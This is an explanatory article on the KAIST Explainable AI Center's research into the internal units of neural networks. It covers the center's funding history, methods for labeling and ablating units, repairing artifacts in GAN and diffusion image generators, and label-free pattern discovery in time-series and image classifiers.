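# KAIST Explainable AI Center: research on the internal units of deep networks

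## The center and what it means to study internal units

The Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) in South Korea develops methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. Its director is Jaesik Choi, a professor in KAIST's Graduate School of AI. In some of its work, the center studies what makes a particular part of a trained neural network active, and what happens to the output when someone switches that part off.

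The center began at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST), where Choi then taught. In 2017 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose UNIST to lead a project on AI that can give reasons for its decisions. UNIST planned to work on it with KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei University's medical center and the AI company AITRICS. When the center opened that September, UNIST said the government would contribute up to 15 billion won through December 2021, and the city of Ulsan another 400 million. Choi moved to KAIST in September 2019, and the center followed in January 2020. In a 2020 workshop notice, KAIST counted about 250 researchers at Korea University, Seoul National University, Yonsei University, UNIST and AITRICS.

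The ministry then chose the center for a second project, to build a "plug and play" platform that non-experts can use to explain their own models. KAIST put the project at 13 billion won over 57 months, and Choi's *Curriculum Vitae* dates it from April 2022 to December 2026. The government also funds others in the field. In *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Choi put its investment in the field at 45 billion won, well above the center's two grants combined.

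In its statement of purpose, the KAIST XAI Center names two applications, medicine and finance, because both gain a lot from AI and run a high risk if nobody can explain it. A doctor who receives an automated diagnosis of pancreatic cancer or dementia needs to know the basis for it. The research on internal units is more basic. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) worked on generated pictures of churches, bedrooms and faces in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*. Cho, Chang and colleagues (2020) used recordings such as hand gestures captured by motion sensors in *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes*.

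Neither paper names the center in its author list. The affiliations given are KAIST or UNIST, and Choi adds INEEJI, a company he founded in 2019 and still runs. The papers are connected to the center through Choi, his Statistical Artificial Intelligence Lab, and their funding. Both acknowledge grant 2017-0-01779, labelled "XAI", whose year and label match the founding project. The KAIST XAI Center's own publication list is much broader and includes partners' work on Alzheimer's diagnosis and quantum chemistry, but for research on internal units, the center in practice means Choi's laboratory and his students.

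### Layers, units and activations

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced and computes new ones from them. The basic operation is a weighted sum followed by a simple non-linear function, very often one that replaces negative results with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's and b are values that training has set, and a is the resulting activation. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the activations change with each new input.

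Image networks are often convolutional. Each unit (also called a channel or a filter) in a convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image. This produces a grid of activations, the unit's activation map, which shows how strongly the unit's pattern is present at each position. A single number in the grid is an element. AlexNet, an image classifier that appears throughout this literature, has 256 units in its fifth and last convolutional layer, each with a map of 13 by 13 elements. In a network for time series, the map is a single row whose elements correspond to moments in time. Each element depends on a limited part of the input, called its receptive field, which is larger in deeper layers.

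The terminology is inconsistent. Cho and colleagues call the map a "channel" and the single number a "node", and they note that earlier papers call the channel a "unit". Other researchers use "neuron" for either the map or the number.

Most explanation methods perform attribution, which identifies the parts of the input that mattered for a given output, rather than examining the network's internal units. The result is usually drawn as a heatmap. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, divides the network's output score among the elements of the previous layer, then repeats this backwards until every pixel has a share.

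*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An attribution heatmap concentrated on the snow would expose the mistake in a particular picture, but it would not show which units had come to respond to snow, whether those units also respond to white walls, or which other outputs depend on them. Someone who wants to repair the network needs to know these things. Choi's laboratory has a project with this aim, which KAIST describes as automatically detecting bugs in deep learning models.

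### Observing a unit and intervening on it

The simplest way to study a unit is to run many images through the network and record where the unit is active. If it is consistently active on grass, "grass" is a reasonable label. But this record alone cannot show that the network uses the unit to recognize grass, or that it uses the unit at all.

Suppose a classifier recognizes sheep. Sheep mostly stand on grass, so a unit that responds to grass will be active in most sheep pictures, as will a unit that responds to wool. Both correlate with the answer "sheep", but the classifier may rely on only one of them. To test a unit, a researcher runs the same picture twice, once normally and once with the unit's activation map set to zero. The weights are also the same in both runs, so any difference in the output must come from the change to the unit. This method is called ablation. In a milder form,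 researchers shrink the activations instead of removing them.

Freiesleben's definition requires both kinds of evidence. A part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. By that standard, Freiesleben finds the evidence for concepts in single units very weak, because the units often respond only loosely to their supposed concept and do not play its functional role. Other researchers, such as Olah and colleagues in 2020, read the same literature more favorably and hold that individual units do store separate concepts.

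Ablation can also mislead. If the output stays the same, the unit may still carry the concept, because other units that carry it may compensate. If the output changes, the effect may be partly general damage to the network, since later layers now receive a combination of activations that did not occur in training. Careful experiments therefore also ablate randomly chosen units for comparison.

### Network Dissection

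The center's papers take much of their method from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a way to label units automatically. Before this, people had to look at the images that activated a unit most and decide what they had in common. *Network Dissection* instead treated each unit as if it were a program for outlining some object in a picture, and measured how well it did.

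To get outlines to compare with, they first merged five existing image collections into one, Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most concepts are labeled down to the pixel, so each image has a mask showing exactly which pixels belong to, say, a lamp.

1. Pass every Broden image through the network and store the unit's activation map.
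2. Find the unit's own threshold, the value that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the mask and mark as active every cell that reaches the threshold.
4. For each concept, measure how far the active region and the mask coincide, and give the unit the label of the best-scoring concept.

The score in the last step is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a unit has 20 active cells and a lamp mask has 25, with 15 cells in both. Together they cover 20 + 25 − 15 = 30 cells, so the IoU is 15/30 = 0.5. Because the score divides by the union, a unit that was active everywhere would score badly despite covering the whole lamp, and so would a unit that was active on only one cell of it. Bau and colleagues add up the intersections over all relevant images, add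 up the unions, and then divide the first total by the second.

In practice, 0.5 would be a remarkably high score. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and the ResNet units shown on their project page, with labels such as "house", "dog" and "train", score between 0.087 and 0.293. Scores are low partly because a unit that is active on 0.5% of the image area cannot score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of it, even if every active cell falls inside the mask. Still, 0.04 is a low threshold, and a unit that exceeds it may miss most instances of its concept.

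Two checks suggest that the labels are still meaningful. Bau and colleagues showed human raters 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described them. For the fifth-layer AlexNet units that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. They accepted only 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer, because Broden has too few words for simple colors and textures.

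The second check tested whether single units are worth studying. An earlier result had suggested that random mixtures of units are as interpretable as single units, which would mean that single units have no special status. Bau and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the 256 fifth-layer units of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it exactly, yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. So training does tend to align concepts with individual units, at least in part.

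The 2017 method involves observing units without altering them. Bau and colleagues studied the causal role of units in a later version, published in 2020.

### Missing masks and spread-out concepts

Network Dissection cannot find a concept that nobody has outlined. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a perfectly understandable concept will score poorly if the concept is absent from Broden. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating textual explanations of units, likewise describes the method as constrained to data sets with pixel-level masks. Such masks take a lot of time to draw. Tousi and colleagues, who wanted to locate defects in generated images, judged it too slow to outline the defective regions by hand. Cho and colleagues note that for sensor recordings the masks mostly do not exist. They would also be harder to make than image masks, because few people could mark where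 one meaningful shape in an accelerometer signal ends and the next begins.

The other difficulty is that a concept may be spread across several units. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) point out in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts to encode. AlexNet's fifth layer, for instance, has 256 units, while the Broden dataset alone has 1,197 concepts. At least some concepts must therefore have a distributed representation, in which many units together encode one concept.

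To measure this, Fong and Vedaldi thresholded the units as Bau and colleagues had done, then learned a weight for every unit in the layer so that the weighted sum of the thresholded maps would reproduce a concept's mask. They compared this combination with the best single unit on images held back from training. The combination did at least as well for 91.6% of the concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 75.7% in the fifth. Where it did worse, the concept usually had very few example images or covered less than 1% of the picture, so the failures reflect the fitting more than the network. In the fifth layer, the number of units that gave the best outlines ranged from 8 for materials and object parts to 16 for objects and 128 for colors.

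A single unit can also serve several concepts. In the outlining task, around 15% of first-layer units were the best single unit for 20 or more concepts, when an even distribution would have given each about 11. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with more concepts than units, some unit has to come first for several of them. Individual examples are more informative. Unit 66 in the fifth layer responds to sheep, horses and cows, and on inspection seems to respond to the torso of a grazing animal, which is arguably one concept that Broden has no label for. A unit that responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic, is harder to label because any single label will be wrong part of the time.

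Single-unit scores are still useful. For about 80% of the concepts in the third to fifth layers, Fong and Vedaldi found a significant correlation between a unit's own IoU and its weight in the combination. A high-scoring unit contributes to representing the concept but may not represent it alone, so ablating only the top-scoring unit may leave most of the concept in place.

Net2Vec needs masks to learn its weights, so it can trace a concept spread across units only if someone has already outlined that concept in images. Chang (2024), a member of Choi's laboratory, asked in a seminar talk, "Without supervision, can we still uncover the learned representations?" The laboratory has tried several substitutes for masks. Tousi and colleagues used a classifier's heatmap instead of hand-drawn defect masks, Cho and colleagues clustered the signal segments that activate a unit, and a 2024 paper by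 Chang, Kwon and Choi grouped images by which units are active together.

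## Finding and repairing defective units in image generators

In 2021 and 2022, Choi's laboratory published three methods for repairing an image generator without retraining it, by weakening some of its internal activations. The methods differ mainly in how they find the activations responsible for a defect, which is harder than weakening them.

The generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), each made up of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The discriminator scores generated images and real photographs on how real they look. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two groups apart, and adjusts the generator to raise the scores of its images. After training, the generator works alone and produces a new image from each new latent code.

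Many of these images contain artifacts, such as a transparent church or a face whose hair merges with the background. Tousi and colleagues worked mainly with PGGAN, a GAN from 2018, and found artifacts in 17% of the churches it generated, 39% of the faces and 41% of the bedrooms. The discriminator did not reliably separate defective images from normal ones. Its scores for the two groups overlapped, and faces with similar background defects received different scores.

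### Measuring the quality of generated images

The most common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception converts each image into a list of activations, and the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists summarize each set:

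FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID means that the two sets of images are more alike. The score depends on how many images are used, so it is only safe to compare FIDs from the same experiment. It also combines realism and variety in a single number. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) found two versions of a face generator with almost equal FIDs. One made good faces with limited variety, while nearly all of the other's faces were broken.

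For single images, the same authors proposed the realism score. A classifier again turns every image into a point. Each real image is the center of a sphere that just reaches its third-nearest real neighbor. To score a generated image, the method divides each sphere's radius by the distance from its center to the generated image and keeps the largest result. A score above 1 means that the generated image lies inside at least one sphere, so it is about as close to a real image as other real images are.

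### Ranking units by FID

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, extended Network Dissection from classifiers to GANs and added ablation. For each of the 512 units in one layer of a PGGAN, they looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that activated it most. In about ten minutes, they identified 20 units whose images had visible defects. Setting these units to zero lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14 on images that had activated them strongly, while ablating 20 random units gave 43.17. Human raters found the repaired image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for random ablation.

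Bau and colleagues also automated the search. For each unit, they generated 200,000 images, kept the 10,000 that activated it most, and computed the FID of that subset against real images. They suspected that the units with the highest FIDs were defective. Of the 20 highest-scoring units, 10 were also on the hand-picked list.

This ranking can be misleading because a subset can have a high FID for being unusual rather than defective. In a church generator, for example, Tousi and colleagues found that unit 134 had the fifth-highest FID of 512 units, although the images that activated it looked natural.

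### The defective score and sequential correction

Tousi and colleagues therefore looked for units that are active where the defect appears in the image. They labeled 2,000 generated images by hand as normal or artifact, and trained a classifier to separate artifacts, normal generated images and real photographs. They trained only its last layer, since the rest came from an existing network, ResNet-18.

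To find the defect within an image, they applied Grad-CAM, an attribution method, to the classifier. Grad-CAM weights each activation map in a late layer by how strongly the class score depends on it, and adds the weighted maps into a heatmap. For the class "artifact", the bright region serves as a mask of the defect. They then thresholded each generator unit as in Network Dissection, and compared the active region A with the mask M in each of N artifact images:

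DS = (1/N) Σ |A ∩ M| / |A ∪ M|

This defective score is the unit's average IoU with the defects. Unlike in Network Dissection, every image counts equally, however small its defect.

Ablating the 20 highest-scoring units of layer 6 removed some artifacts, such as a shadow over a church, but did not remove a hole in a wall or texture errors. The texture errors depended on more units than those in the top 20. Tousi and colleagues removed the error by ablating 15 texture units they had picked by hand. Simply ablating more units did not solve the problem, because it also degraded trees and buildings.

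Their answer, sequential correction, weakens many units a little instead of switching a few off. It starts at the first layer, computes the activations h, and multiplies the 20% of units with the highest scores by a reducing factor:

h ← λ(1 − DS)h

The scores are first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.9. A unit with a rescaled score of 0.5 keeps 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of its activation, and a unit with a score of 1 keeps nothing. The next layer computes its activations from the weakened ones, and these are then weakened in the same way, up to layer 6. Continuing to layer 9 or 12 made FID much worse.

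The test used 1,000 artifact images from each of three PGGANs:

| FID (lower is better) | Churches | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact images, uncorrected | 46.95 | 61.17 | 36.16 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 67.46 | 42.10 |
| Units chosen by FID ablated | 40.66 | 48.48 | 44.37 |
| Units chosen by defective score ablated | 32.82 | 44.93 | 35.40 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 40.71 | 34.71 |
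| Normal generated images | 22.37 | 29.15 | 29.80 |

Normal images from the same generator are a realistic target for correction. Sequential correction closed 94% of the gap to them for churches, 64% for bedrooms and only 23% for faces. The weak result for faces is surprising, since Tousi and colleagues had used the face generator to choose the number of units and the last layer.

Human raters saw more improvement in the faces than FID measured. They looked at 500 corrected images per generator and relabeled 53% of the faces, 55% of the churches and 47% of the bedrooms as normal. They judged that 96% of the faces, 86% of the churches and 96% of the bedrooms had improved. According to the supplement by Tousi and colleagues, the raters unanimously still considered between 32% and 40% of the corrected images artifacts. So the method usually helps, and fully repairs about half of the images.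 The raters assessed only sequential correction, not the random ablation used as a control in the FID test.

The method improved newer generators much less. StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2020, uses different convolution weights for each image, which makes it hard to make one list of defective units for the whole network. Tousi and colleagues therefore scored the units separately for each image, using that image's Grad-CAM mask. On 100 defective StyleGAN2 faces, FID fell from 117.91 to 113.08. On U-net GAN, it fell from 145.15 to 143.85.

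Some corrections also changed things that were not defects. Glasses and sunglasses vanished from faces when only the background needed repair. One face lost its stains but turned to a different angle, and one church had its door repaired but its structure changed. Tousi and colleagues suspect that the classifier had picked up unwanted features, which would explain the glasses. The defective score cannot correct such a mistake, because it measures overlap with whatever region the classifier used. They attribute the changes in angle and structure to averaging, since a unit that is defective on average may be useful in a particular image. A variant that weakens activations only inside the image's own mask leaves the rest of the picture mostly unchanged.

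### Sharp peaks in the latent space

Hand-labeling must be repeated for each new type of image. Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, used neither the labels nor the classifier. They began with a generated face with an unnatural red background. An element in the unit for the red region was active only for latent codes close to the one that had produced the face, while an element in the unit for the mouth, which looked fine, stayed active over a much wider range of codes.

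Their measure, the curvature of local activation, expresses how narrow the range is. Take an element with activation g(z₀) at the latent code z₀, and change one number of the code at a time. Increase it until the activation reaches zero, at a distance p₊, and decrease it until the same happens, at p₋, which is negative. If the activation has not reached zero after a distance of 30, stop there. With e for the direction of the change, the slopes on the two sides and the curvature are:

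s₊ = (g(z₀ + p₊e) − g(z₀)) / p₊

s₋ = (g(z₀ + p₋e) − g(z₀)) / p₋

C = (s₊ − s₋) / (p₊ − p₋)

The element's final value is the average of C over all the numbers in the latent code. Suppose the activation is 2 and falls to zero at +2 and −2. The slopes are −1 and 1, and C is (−1 − 1)/4 = −0.5. If it falls to zero only at +20 and −20, the slopes are −0.1 and 0.1, and C is −0.2/40 = −0.005. A peak ten times narrower is a hundred times more curved. Doubling the activation also doubles the curvature.

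To score an image, Jeong and colleagues add up the curvatures in one layer, counting only those that bend back towards zero. They generated 10,000 images per generator and compared the 1,000 with the highest totals to the 1,000 with the lowest. For the repair, they reused sequential correction on the high-curvature images, with a unit's average curvature in place of its defective score. The table gives average realism scores, where higher is better:

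| Generator and images | Random images | Low curvature | High curvature | High curvature, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN, bedrooms | 1.028 | 1.042 | 1.017 | 1.002 |
| PGGAN, churches | 1.036 | 1.059 | 1.012 | 1.000 |
| PGGAN, faces | 1.076 | 1.132 | 1.011 | 1.018 |
| StyleGAN2, cars | 1.066 | 1.084 | 1.044 | 1.061 |
| StyleGAN2, cats | 1.048 | 1.071 | 1.027 | 1.047 |
| StyleGAN2, horses | 1.056 | 1.046 | 1.053 | 1.054 |
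| StyleGAN2, faces | 1.075 | 1.077 | 1.069 | 1.097 |

Detection worked in six of the seven cases. On horses the ranking reversed, and the images expected to be good scored lowest of all. Jeong and colleagues still call the results consistent. Perceptual path length, which measures how abruptly the image changes when the latent code changes slightly, gives them some support, since it was worse for the high-curvature group in all seven cases. But a sharply peaked activation is itself an abrupt response to the latent code, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with an unrelated measure would be.

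Correction lowered realism for the PGGAN bedroom and church generators, the two where the defective score had worked best. Jeong and colleagues suggest that severe artifacts in these generators need a more sophisticated method than simple ablation. Correction raised the realism score for the other five generators, though by only 0.001 for horses.

Jeong and colleagues offer a partial explanation, based on training, for why defects have narrow peaks. If an element lowers the discriminator's score for an image, a training step pushes the element's activation towards zero. Over many steps, the range of latent codes that activate the element shrinks. If training ends before the range disappears, a narrow peak remains, and a latent code that falls on it produces a defect. They derive this for a linearized version of the original GAN and leave the full theory open. Consistent with this explanation,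 curvature rose across checkpoints from PGGAN's training as the active region of a defective element shrank.

Doing without labels takes more computing time. On a single graphics card, processing one latent code took 5.6 seconds for PGGAN and 26.4 seconds for StyleGAN2, so scoring 10,000 StyleGAN2 images would take about three days.

### Elements that are rarely active

Another way to find defects, which takes less work, is to measure how often each element is active. In *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, Hwanil Choi, Chang and Jaesik Choi (2022) ran 30,000 latent codes through a generator and recorded how often each element's activation was above zero. In defective regions they found many elements that were rarely active elsewhere. Their repair sets an element to zero if it is active for at most 30% of latent codes. They apply it in a few early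 layers, which determine the layout of the image.

On 1,300 defective StyleGAN2 faces, this lowered FID from 48.9 to 29.6, the best result among 24 combinations of layers and cutoffs. With a cutoff of 70%, FID rose to 277.7 because many of the elements removed were needed for every face. Ablating only the frequently active elements made faces collapse and left artifacts in some other images.

As a control, Choi and colleagues set a random 30% of the active elements to zero in the same layers, and FID rose to 178.0. This comparison is not decisive, because the random condition may have removed a different number of elements. In the earliest layer alone, random ablation gave an FID of 43.5, slightly better than the 44.9 from removing the rare elements.

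Rare elements also contribute to variety. Choi and colleagues sorted 50,000 generated images by their number of active rare elements and compared the top and bottom 2,000. For StyleGAN2 faces, precision, the share of generated images that fall inside spheres around real ones, was 0.76 for images with many rare elements and 0.91 for those with few. Recall, the share of real images that fall inside spheres around generated ones, was 0.48 and 0.22 respectively. All six generators tested showed this trade-off. A repair that targets unusual features will therefore remove some that are uncommon but not defective, possibly including glasses. The method also works less well on images that are not aligned the way portraits are, because fewer of the generator's elements are then necessary for every image.

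### Repair in diffusion models

Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, using the same network every time. Each unit therefore produces an activation map at every step, and anyone repairing the model has to choose when to intervene as well as where.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, carried the repair over to these models with a method called DUNE, partly under the center's "plug and play" grant. Earlier research had linked artifacts to regions where the network's output changes abruptly between steps. DUNE looks for such jumps inside the network. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, which compresses the image to a low resolution and then expands it again, and DUNE works at the most compressed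 layer:

1. Divide the activations by the current noise level, which makes different steps comparable.
2. Keep a running average z̄ of each element, made up of 70% of the old average and 30% of the new value z.
3. At each step, compute log|z/z̄| against the previous average, and mark the 10% of elements with the highest values.
4. Shrink the marked elements, and continue.

An element that stays at its average gets log 1 = 0, and one that triples gets log 3 ≈ 1.1. The repair happens during the first 40% of the steps, when the image's overall content forms. In diffusion models built on transformers, which have no compressed layer, DUNE acts three-quarters of the way through the network and moves the marked elements towards their running average.

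Lim and colleagues tested five models, counting malformed bodies with HADM, a detector trained to find defects such as extra fingers. The HADM score fell by 62% to 67% on the three U-Net models, for example from 0.227 to 0.074 on SDXL. It fell less on the two transformer models, from 0.316 to 0.254 and from 0.294 to 0.283. FID improved on all five, but only by 0.11 to 0.95. This may be partly because the test covers all generated images, whereas the GAN papers measured FID on defective ones. In a separate survey, 50 volunteers preferred the corrected images from two older diffusion models in 83% to 93% of their choices.

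Shrinking a random 10% of the elements in SDXL raised FID from 18.86 to 18.92, while DUNE lowered it to 18.75. The choice of elements seems to matter, but the differences are tiny, and the random control was tested on FID, not on HADM, where DUNE's gain is large. The choice of layer matters more. Lim and colleagues tried five depths on PixArt-Σ, one of the transformer models, and only the one they adopted gave a better FID than the unmodified model.

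DUNE finds anomalous activations and weakens them, as earlier methods did, but it doesn't reuse their list of defective units. It makes a new selection for every image and every step, marking 10% of the elements even when the image has no defect. In such images the marked elements are spread evenly instead of clustered in one place, and Lim and colleagues found that shrinking a random 10% makes almost no visible difference.

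The laboratory has also changed the activations of diffusion models to make their pictures more creative, rather than to repair defects. Adding the word "creative" to a prompt seldom has much effect, so Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Creative Generation on Stable Diffusion-based Models*, amplified selected activations during denoising.

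## Finding shared patterns without human labels in time series and images

The repair methods start from a visible defect, but someone who wants to know what a classifier's units respond to in general has none. Network Dissection needs masks that most sensor recordings lack. Cho and colleagues could still use most of that method to see where in a recording a unit was active, but they couldn't do its last step, which is to choose the best-matching label.

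Choi's laboratory has published three methods that work without labels. They use the network's activations to find typical pieces of data or to group similar ones. A person then has to work out what the members of a group share.

### Clustering the segments that activate a unit

The 2020 method, clustered pattern of highly activated period (CPHAP), works on convolutional networks for time series:

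1. Run the training data through the network and find, for each unit, the value that only 5% of its activations exceed. Elements above this threshold count as highly active.
2. Trace each highly active element back to the stretch of the recording in its receptive field.
3. Pool the stretches from all units in a layer and sort them into 64 clusters.
4. For each cluster, compute the mean and the variance at every time step.

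The network's design determines the length of a receptive field. In one of the networks that Cho and colleagues tested, a first-layer filter spans 15 time steps, so each element depends on 15 steps. If the filter moves one step at a time (a stride of 1), three adjacent elements depend on steps 1–15, 2–16 and 3–17. When all three are highly active, their overlapping receptive fields cover 17 steps in total. A second-layer filter spans 11 first-layer elements, which adds 10 steps and makes the receptive field 25 steps long. By the ninth layer, it is 91 steps long. Clustering needs pieces of equal length, so each layer gets its own clusters, and the resulting patterns are one receptive field long.

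The clustering tool is a self-organizing map, here a grid of 8 by 8 cells. Each cell starts with a random curve. For every segment, the algorithm finds the cell with the most similar curve and moves that curve and those of nearby cells towards the segment. Eventually the cells hold typical shapes, and neighboring cells hold similar ones. Cho and colleagues tried three other clustering methods and chose this one partly for its layout. In a network trained on hand gestures, unit 1 of the second layer responded to eight clusters that lay close together on the grid, so it seems to respond to variations of a single shape.

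The mean shows a cluster's typical shape, and the variance shows how far its members stray from that shape at each moment. Cho and colleagues call the variance "uncertainty", but it describes the spread of the data, not the network's confidence in its answer. It is meant to help a user judge whether a segment of a new recording is common or unusual. Test segments that fitted their cluster poorly deviated at moments when the variance was already large.

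Units in the first layers responded to short events such as a steep rise or fall. Some units in the fourth and fifth layers responded to a W shape, which appeared as a smoother U in the seventh. The method explains part of this difference, because deeper layers have longer receptive fields and averaging longer segments tends to lose detail.

To connect units with classes, Cho and colleagues counted how often each unit responded to each cluster and how often each cluster occurred in each class, then multiplied the two tables. Unit 10, for example, responded mostly to a W shape that is common in class 6. From a similar match, they infer that unit 52 plays a major role in recognizing class 2, but the counts show only that the unit is active on a shape common in that class. Cho and colleagues did not switch the unit off to see whether the network would then miss the class.

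### Testing the segments against relevance scores

Cho and colleagues tested whether the segments matter to the unit itself. For comparison, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starting it from a unit's highly active elements instead of the network's output. In its basic form, LRP passes each score back to earlier elements in proportion to what they contributed. If one element contributed 3 and another 1, a score of 8 splits into 6 and 2.

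The test kept either the CPHAP segments or an equal number of time steps with high LRP scores. It then altered a random share of the remaining steps and measured how much the unit's activations changed. The table shows how much less they changed with CPHAP than with LRP on the gesture data, in percent with standard deviations:

| Alteration | 20% of other steps | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by Gaussian noise | 5.7 ± 4.0 | 4.9 ± 2.0 | 5.1 ± 1.9 |
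| Sign reversed | 4.9 ± 3.7 | 0.3 ± 3.6 | 2.5 ± 2.9 |
| Set to zero | 5.9 ± 3.5 | 0.3 ± 4.2 | −0.4 ± 3.2 |

CPHAP kept a lead of about 5% under noise. With the other two alterations, the lead exceeded its standard deviation only in the lightest case. LRP may do well under zeroing because it scores a time step by its contribution to a weighted sum, and a step set to zero contributes nothing. CPHAP led a control that kept no time steps by 10% to 21%.

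Some of the lead over LRP is guaranteed, because an element depends only on its receptive field and the highly active elements cannot change if their whole fields stay intact. The steps that LRP selects are scattered and leave few receptive fields intact, but even so, LRP comes surprisingly close. The experiment also measures only the unit's activations, so it cannot show whether the segments matter for the network's answer.

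### Choosing real examples instead of averages

The mean of several segments can have a shape that appears in no recording. If two segments each have a single peak of height 1, one at step 5 and the other at step 9, their average has two peaks of height 0.5.

In 2021 the same four researchers replaced the clusters with prototypes, which are actual segments from the data, in a new method called prototypes of temporally activated patterns (PTAP). It collects segments much as CPHAP does, by tracing highly active elements back to their receptive fields. According to OpenXAIProject's *Prototypes of Temporally Activated Patterns*, the page for the method's code, PTAP then selects prototypes using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of examples differ as a whole. The discrepancy is low if the prototypes are similar to many of the collected segments and rises if they are similar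 to one another, so a good selection covers the common shapes without repeating them. A greedy algorithm adds one prototype at a time, always the one that improves the selection most.

PTAP measures the similarity of two segments by comparing the network's internal activations, as Chang (2024) explains in *Understanding Learned Representations in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*. Comparing the curves point by point would treat the two shifted peaks above as very different, even if the network responds to them in the same way. PTAP records the activations of the layer's units at the relevant moment as a list of numbers, called a feature vector. It then stores the inner product of every pair of these vectors in a table called a Gram matrix. For three units, segments with the vectors (3, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 2) have a similarity of 3×2 + 0×0 + 1×2 = 8. A segment with the vector (0, 4, 0)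 has a similarity of 0 to both, however much its curve resembles theirs.

Chang judges the results by whether the segments grouped around each prototype share a coherent shape and whether different prototypes have different shapes. Chang compares the Gram matrix with a radial basis function kernel, a standard similarity measure that decreases with distance, and concludes that the Gram matrix is useful for capturing learned patterns. The segments in one of the Gram matrix's groups shared a clear M shape. But both criteria concern how the groups look to a person, and a group with a coherent shape may not correspond to anything the classifier relies on.

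### Grouping images by which elements are on

CPHAP and PTAP both start from high activations. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, argue that this limits what can be found at the level of a whole layer, and they group inputs by the layer's entire activation profile instead. The laboratory's third method also uses activations from across a layer, but it treats each element as on if its activation is above zero and off otherwise.

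Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, call the list of these states a configuration. They have a mathematical reason for ignoring the size of the activations. In a network built from weighted sums and max(0, …), an element that is on passes on its weighted sum unchanged, and an element that is off passes on zero. Suppose two images have the same configuration in all layers after some layer l. From there on, the network applies the same linear formula to both:

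F(x) = Wxˡ + b

Here xˡ is the list of activations at layer l. W and b depend only on which later elements are on, so the formula can change when a different set of them is on.

The configuration distance between two images is the number of elements whose states differ, generally called the Hamming distance. The configurations 10110 and 11100 differ in the second and fourth positions, so their distance is 2. Real networks have far more elements. In the image classifier VGG19, even the image closest to one photograph of a stage differed from it in 2,741 elements.

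The nearest neighbors of this photograph depended on which distance was used. By configuration distance, the four nearest images all showed people in stage-like places. By Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of activations, the nearest four included a spider web and a dishrag. Cosine distance, which compares the directions of the lists and ignores their overall size, gave three suitable images and a prayer rug. Chang and colleagues add that 375 images were closer to the target than the prayer rug by configuration distance, and call this compelling evidence for their measure. But this uses the measure to confirm itself, so the content of the images is better evidence.

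### Selecting the elements that set a group apart

The nearest neighbors share thousands of states, most of them irrelevant to whatever the images have in common. Chang and colleagues therefore look for a few elements that distinguish the group:

1. Choose a target image and find its k nearest images by configuration distance, counting the target itself. They recommend a k of 5 to 10.
2. Keep only the elements that have the same state in all k images.
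3. For each of these, compare how often it is on among the neighbors with how often it is on among the other images.
4. Select the t elements with the largest difference, usually 9 to 15.
5. Collect every image in which all t elements have the same states as in the neighbors.

The last step defines the Relaxed Decision Region (RDR), which is "relaxed" because it fixes only t states instead of all of them. The region typically contains 25 to 50 images, and a larger t makes it smaller and more specific.

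Greedy algorithms often miss the best overall choice, because an early pick can spoil later ones. That cannot happen here. The objective is to choose elements and required states p so that the neighbors mismatch them rarely and the other images mismatch them often. Since the Hamming distance counts mismatches one element at a time, the quantity to minimize is a sum over the chosen elements:

Σᵢ [P(mismatch at i among neighbors) − P(mismatch at i among other images)]

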